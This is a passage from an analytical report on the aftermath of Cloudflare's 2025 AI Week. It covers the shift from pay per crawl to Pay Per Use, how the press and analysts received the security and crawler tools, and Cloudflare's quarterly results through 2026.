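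Cloudflare's other defence is that the protocol is open, which is true of the signatures. They build on RFC 9421, a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and Cloudflare is working with the IETF to standardise their use for bots. Cloudflare released code that lets websites outside its network check the signatures, and Amazon is among the companies that have adopted the method. But Cloudflare can still refuse a bot that has a valid signature. The open registry that Cloudflare proposed in October 2025 comes closer to answering the objection, because it would let other organisations keep lists of bots and their keys. It would weaken Cloudflare's control only if site owners could easily rely on those lists and enough of them did.

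Cloudflare also sells both crawling and protection from crawlers. In March 2026 it drew attention for a crawler of its own. *Cloudflare's compliant crawler highlights tension* (2026), an article from the trade publication Digiday, described a company caught between publishers and AI firms while "balancing trust, control and monetization". A crawler that obeys site owners' rules is better for publishers than one that doesn't, but a company that sells both services should expect questions about whose interests it will put first.

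### What became of paid crawling

Pay per crawl never reached general release in its original form. In December 2025 Cloudflare let publishers leave some pages, such as homepages, free while charging for the rest, and it gave crawlers 11 specific error codes so their software could handle failed payments. Cloudflare was still taking applications for the private beta in July 2026.

By then Cloudflare had decided to charge for the use of content rather than for each crawl. In *Making AI search smarter* (July 1, 2026), Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into Pay Per Use, starting with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Digiday reported that Ceramic pays when it sends an extract from a publisher's page to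 an AI model, whether or not the final answer cites the page. The amounts were still being tested. You.com's version lets an agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it.

Pay Per Use fits the value of an article better than pay per crawl does, but publishers no longer set the price, because the AI companies bring their own payment models. Use is also harder to check than crawling. Cloudflare can count crawls itself because they pass through its network, but it can't see what happens inside an AI company's answers. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which announced the beta on September 30, the AI companies report their own use of publishers' work. A publisher would need some kind of audit to know whether the reports were complete.

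Cloudflare has kept a way to charge per request in a separate product, the Monetization Gateway. It opened a waiting list for the product in July (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Site owners can charge for a web page, a dataset or a software tool, and buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. The product had reached a closed beta by October 1 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

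AI companies may be more willing to pay for hints about which pages have changed. Conroy estimated that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare can often tell when a page has changed, and its chief executive said in November that OpenAI pays for such hints, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). The hints should save both sides money. They would also lower the crawl-to-refer ratio, but without sending publishers any more readers.

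In their anniversary post, Weiss and colleagues wrote that a market for content had emerged. They argued that blocking had made content scarce, which gave publishers leverage and led to better deals. Their main evidence was a count of more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But many large publishers were negotiating well before Cloudflare changed its defaults in July 2025, and the count doesn't separate deals signed before the change from those signed after. The post included no figures for pay per crawl's revenue, paying crawlers or paid publishers. Weiss and colleagues conceded that licensing was "largely bespoke" and unlikely to fully replace lost advertising and referral income.

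Evidence from outside the company is less encouraging. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reported in October that the big licensing deals appeared to be slowing down, just as some AI companies were starting to pay for content that shows up in answers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. They attributed this mainly to readers seeing the publishers' names less often in AI answers. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the estimate is not very stable, but both versions found a loss. A small publisher that blocks crawlers to gain leverage may lose readers and still not get a deal.

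Payments to publishers vary widely. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from Prebid, an advertising technology organisation, in which direct deals are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. At the lowest rate, a tenth of a cent per page, a site would need a million paid fetches to earn $1,000.

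## How journalists, analysts and investors read the week

News reports on AI Week's security tools for employers mostly repeated Cloudflare's press release, while reports on the crawler tools connected them to the existing dispute between publishers and AI companies over scraping and payment. Analysts and investors said much more about Cloudflare's prospects in AI than about anything it released that week.

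### The security tools

SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare rolls out new defenses for generative AI in the enterprise* (2025), published on the morning of Monday, August 25, covers the same four features as the release, in the same order and with the same examples of risk: an employee who pastes confidential information into a chatbot, and an engineer who deploys an AI application without the security team. It attributes the argument for managing staff use of AI to Cloudflare and omits Prince's line that Cloudflare was "the best place to help any business roll out AI securely".

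SiliconANGLE's other cuts affected the substance. It dropped the release's phrase about all features being available but didn't mention that two of the four were in beta, and it wrote that Cloudflare "now offers" prompt protection. It also cut the word "ultimately" from the release's promise about MCP traffic, which makes a long-term aim sound like something customers could already do. The article quotes nobody from outside Cloudflare.

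Help Net Security's *Cloudflare secures sensitive data without fully restricting AI usage* reproduces most of the announcement, including "ultimately" and the phrase about availability. *Cloudflare Releases New Zero Trust Tools for Secure AI Adoption and Deployment*, in the trade magazine Database Trends and Applications (DBTA), is a shorter version that adds "according to the company" and "the company said". Neither contains new reporting, so the claims that appear in all three publications come from one source.

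Cloudflare's list of its press coverage, *Recent news*, has eight items for August 26 and 27, seven with headlines about the security tools. They include reports from Japan, France and the German-speaking countries. The list leaves out SiliconANGLE's Monday article, and these dates fall before the crawler announcements of August 28, so it can't show which subject drew more coverage over the whole week.

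### The crawler tools

Neowin's *Cloudflare's AI Crawl Control exits beta with support for customizable 402 responses* opened with two examples of sites affected by AI crawlers. Reddit had sued Anthropic for training Claude on its posts, and a Neowin reader called Gerowen had to fend off AI bots from a reference library he hosts on a home server in rural Kentucky. The new tool suits Reddit's problem better, because a company with a large archive may want to invite licensing offers, while a hobbyist with an overloaded server mostly needs the requests to stop.

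PPC Land (2025), which covers the advertising business, described the tool alongside other attempts to get publishers paid. In June, Google introduced Offerwall, which lets publishers ask readers to make a small payment or watch an advertisement. In August, the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, formed a working group on payment for AI use of content, with 80 executives from publishers, cloud companies and start-ups. PPC Land cited the lab's estimates that AI search summaries reduce publishers' traffic by 20% to 60% on average, and by up to 90% for niche sites, at a cost of $2 billion a year. The range is wide, and the lab has some interest in a high figure because it is developing ways to charge AI companies.

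PPC Land appears to have been wrong to describe L402, an open-source payment protocol, as a critical part of Cloudflare's implementation. L402 is a separate project that also uses the 402 code, which may explain the confusion. Cloudflare's customisable 402 responses carried only a message. When Prince discussed payment protocols with investors two months later, he named x402, which Cloudflare was working on with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

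PPC Land also accepted Cloudflare's view that a billion 402 responses a day showed demand. Neither PPC Land nor Neowin quoted a publisher that had won a licence through such a response, or an AI company that had received one, so their readers learned more about why the tool existed than about whether it worked.

### What drew less notice, and what customers asked about

AI inside Cloudflare's own products seems to have drawn the least press attention of the week's four themes. Cloudflare announced most of it on Friday, August 29, just before the US Labor Day weekend, which probably reduced coverage. The developer tools drew coverage mainly from specialist publications such as Analytics India Magazine and, later, InfoQ.

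Customers' interests were somewhat different, according to Kenny Johnson, a Cloudflare product manager. In Cloudflare TV's *Everything Announced at Cloudflare AI Week 2025* (2025), he called the excitement about AI Gateway "a pleasant surprise". He thought developers liked it because they didn't want to depend on one model when models were changing quickly. He also reported strong interest in the voice and video tools.

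For security customers, Johnson named prompt detection and logging, and MCP server portals. He had spoken to "almost two or three customers every single day" since the post on portals came out. Cloudflare broadcast the interview on September 2, but Johnson's remarks suggest he recorded it on the Friday of AI Week. If so, he had held about ten conversations, with people interested enough to talk to a product manager. That is a reasonable sign that portals met a need, but weak evidence of how many companies went on to use them.

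### Was Cloudflare the only one, or the first?

All three reports on the Monday release quoted Prince's claim that Cloudflare was "the only company today" to combine a zero trust platform, a full set of AI development products and a global network. None of the reports compared Cloudflare with a competitor.

The claim is doubtful. Google had sold a zero trust product, BeyondCorp Enterprise, since 2021. It also had Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI applications, and one of the largest private networks in the world. Microsoft had a similar combination by 2024, when it released its Entra services for controlling employees' access to the internet and private applications.

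Prince could answer that these companies offer the parts but don't treat the network as their main business. He argued roughly this at an investor forum run by the bank KeyBanc on August 12, 2025, saying that the big cloud companies would always build some network services but would put storage first, according to the transcript in *Cloudflare at KeyBanc Forum* (2025). That may be a good reason to prefer Cloudflare, but in giving it he concedes that others sell competing services.

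The other claim, about the scans of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts, appears in the headline of an AI Technology Insights article on Cloudflare's press list, "Cloudflare Becomes First CASB to Integrate with ChatGPT, Claude, and Google Gemini". A CASB, or cloud access security broker, checks how a company uses outside online services. Two competitors, Netskope and Zscaler, had announced connections to ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, so the idea of scanning an AI provider's business accounts wasn't new. Cloudflare may still have been the first to cover all three, but this would be a modest achievement because its Gemini scan could check so little.

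### What the analysts said

Forrester, a technology research firm, did not mention AI Week in its report on Cloudflare's October conference in Las Vegas, *Developer-Led Growth Meets Enterprise-Grade Security And Distributed Infrastructure At Cloudflare Connect 2025* (2025). Forrester was fairly positive about Cloudflare's AI security, which it considered a logical extension of the company's older products. But it was "skeptical" of the word "firewall" for AI products, because they have more to do with discovery and safe use than with controlling access. This is a fair criticism of the name Firewall for AI. Cloudflare dropped the name the following March but gave no sign that Forrester was the reason.

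Forrester also noticed that the customers who presented zero trust projects at the conference were all technically adventurous companies. It wrote that Cloudflare provides the components, but "there may be some assembly required". The same probably applies to the AI Week controls that depend on zero trust, since a customer has to route and decrypt its employees' traffic before it can inspect their prompts. Forrester disclosed no payment from Cloudflare for the post.

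Cloudflare and the consulting firm Accenture paid for a November 2025 paper by the research firm IDC, and Cloudflare hosts it on its website. The paper, *Strategies to Address Emerging AI Security Needs with a Cloud-Centric Approach* (Harris and Rodriguez, 2025), describes Firewall for AI and AI Crawl Control but reports no tests of either. It also recommends that readers consider the two sponsors' partnership. A notice at the end states that publication does not mean IDC endorses the sponsors' products.

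The paper is more useful for its survey, which IDC conducted in April 2025, before AI Week. It asked organisations how they planned to protect their generative AI applications:

| Plan | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Mainly buy products made for the purpose | 41% |
| Combine existing and dedicated products | 31% |
| Mainly use the application security they already have | 24% |

This is somewhat at odds with Cloudflare's case for buying everything from one platform. Harris and Rodriguez expect the combined approach to become more popular, which would suit Cloudflare better. They also criticise Cloudflare's application security packages, saying they work best for mature businesses that already know what they need. The criticism is mild, but it deserves some weight because Cloudflare sponsored the paper.

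Forrester and IDC did not assess AI Week as a whole, and neither did the stock analysts whose views Quartz collected after Cloudflare's results in February 2026.

### What investors heard

At the KeyBanc forum 13 days before AI Week, Prince talked to investors about running AI models on Cloudflare's network and finding a new way to pay content creators. According to the published summary of the event, Cloudflare expected half of all AI inference (running a trained model) to happen on networks like its own. But when Prince explained the company's recent growth, he started with its rebuilt sales team and its success in Asia.

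The setting was friendly. The KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, who had worked on Cloudflare's IPO in an earlier job, had emailed his questions in advance. He said Cloudflare's staff had struck one out, but he asked it anyway.

On October 30, 2025, in its first results after AI Week, Cloudflare (2025) reported quarterly revenue of $562.0 million, up 31% from a year earlier. Growth had accelerated for two quarters in a row, so the improvement began before AI Week. In Cloudflare's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Prince again gave much of the credit to the sales team.

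Cloudflare gained nearly 30,000 paying customers in the quarter, a record, which brought its total to about 296,000. Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, attributed this partly to users of the free service who took out small paid accounts for developer products around AI Week and September's Birthday Week. He didn't say how many customers came from each week.

The company's other figures give a rough idea of how much money was involved. Its 4,009 large customers, which each pay more than $100,000 a year, provided 73% of revenue. The others paid an average of about $520 each for the quarter. If all 30,000 additional customers had paid that much, the total would have been about $16 million, or less than 3% of revenue. The actual amount was probably much smaller, because many had small accounts and some joined only in the last days of September. AI Week could account for only part of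 it. The estimate leaves out any extra spending by existing customers.

Prince described several contracts that came closer to the week's products:

- A web infrastructure company agreed to pay $1.2 million over 14 months for AI Crawl Control and Bot Management, an older product. This is the clearest link between AI Week and a sale, but it comes to about $86,000 a month, and AI Crawl Control was partly a new name for a tool Cloudflare already had.
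- A digital media company signed a three-year contract worth $22.8 million. Prince called AI "the decisive factor" and saw the deal as a route to pay per crawl. The customer had tested Cloudflare for eight months before signing, so it was interested long before AI Week.
- An industrial company bought a $2.2 million package that included data loss prevention and account scanning, the product lines to which Cloudflare had just added AI features. Prince said it chose Cloudflare for simplicity, performance and lower costs, and didn't mention AI.

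Prince also said that AI inference was still a "relatively de minimis portion" of revenue. Seifert then explained that "de minimis" meant no customer accounted for more than 2% of revenue. That doesn't fully clarify how much revenue comes from AI inference, since a company could earn a great deal from it without depending on any one customer.

Shaul Eyal, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked about Cloudflare's work for publishers. He mentioned the many product announcements at Birthday Week and the Las Vegas conference, but not AI Week. Prince replied that media companies were getting "markedly better" deals from AI firms, but gave no figures.

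### The results through 2026

Over the next year, revenue growth accelerated and AI took a larger place in management's explanations.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | What management emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $562.0 million | 31% | Sales execution and large customers |
| October–December 2025 | $614.5 million | 34% | AI agents and automated traffic |
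| January–March 2026 | $639.8 million | 34% | AI's effect on the internet and software |
| April–June 2026 | $696.1 million | 36% | Developer platform and AI agents |
| July–September 2026 | $782.5 million | 39% | Demand from large businesses |

Cloudflare's shares rose about 10% after the February results, Quartz reported. The investment bank Baird upgraded the stock, and Jonathan Ho of William Blair argued that AI draws on many more websites than a person would visit, which benefits a company that handles that traffic. Analysts' price targets ranged from $140 at Guggenheim, which advised selling, to $300 at KeyBanc. They disagreed mainly about how much of this expected benefit the share price already reflected.

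In May, Cloudflare (2026) quoted Prince as saying that AI was "shaping up to be the biggest tailwind" in the company's history. Cloudflare also announced it would cut about 1,100 jobs, roughly a fifth of its workforce. According to UC Today's *Cloudflare Q2 Earnings Beat Expectations as AI Growth Meets Workforce Cuts*, Prince and his co-founder Michelle Zatlyn presented the cuts as a reorganisation around AI rather than ordinary cost cutting.

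On the next call, Seifert singled out Workers, the platform on which developers run code in Cloudflare's network, and traffic from AI agents. StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call, also records a five-year, $31.8 million contract with a media company that wanted to stop aggressive scraping and speed up its service. The crawler announcements were meant to attract this kind of customer, but Prince said the contract was for application services and zero trust, two broad product groups, and he did not mention AI Crawl Control.

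Revenue for the third quarter of 2026, reported on November 5, was $782 million, well above the $736 million to $737 million that Cloudflare (2026) had forecast in the summer. In a statement quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cloudflare hits $782M revenue with fastest growth in nearly four years* (2026), Prince called it the company's "best quarter ever". Annualised revenue passed $3 billion, a quarter earlier than Seifert had expected. Cloudflare still made a net loss of $34.1 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

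MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) attributes the growth to demand for AI cybersecurity, while Prince cited demand from large businesses more generally in the earnings release. Some of that revenue may well have come from AI Week products, such as MCP server portals or the renamed Firewall for AI. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Cloudflare reports revenue by region and customer size and gives no separate figures for these products.
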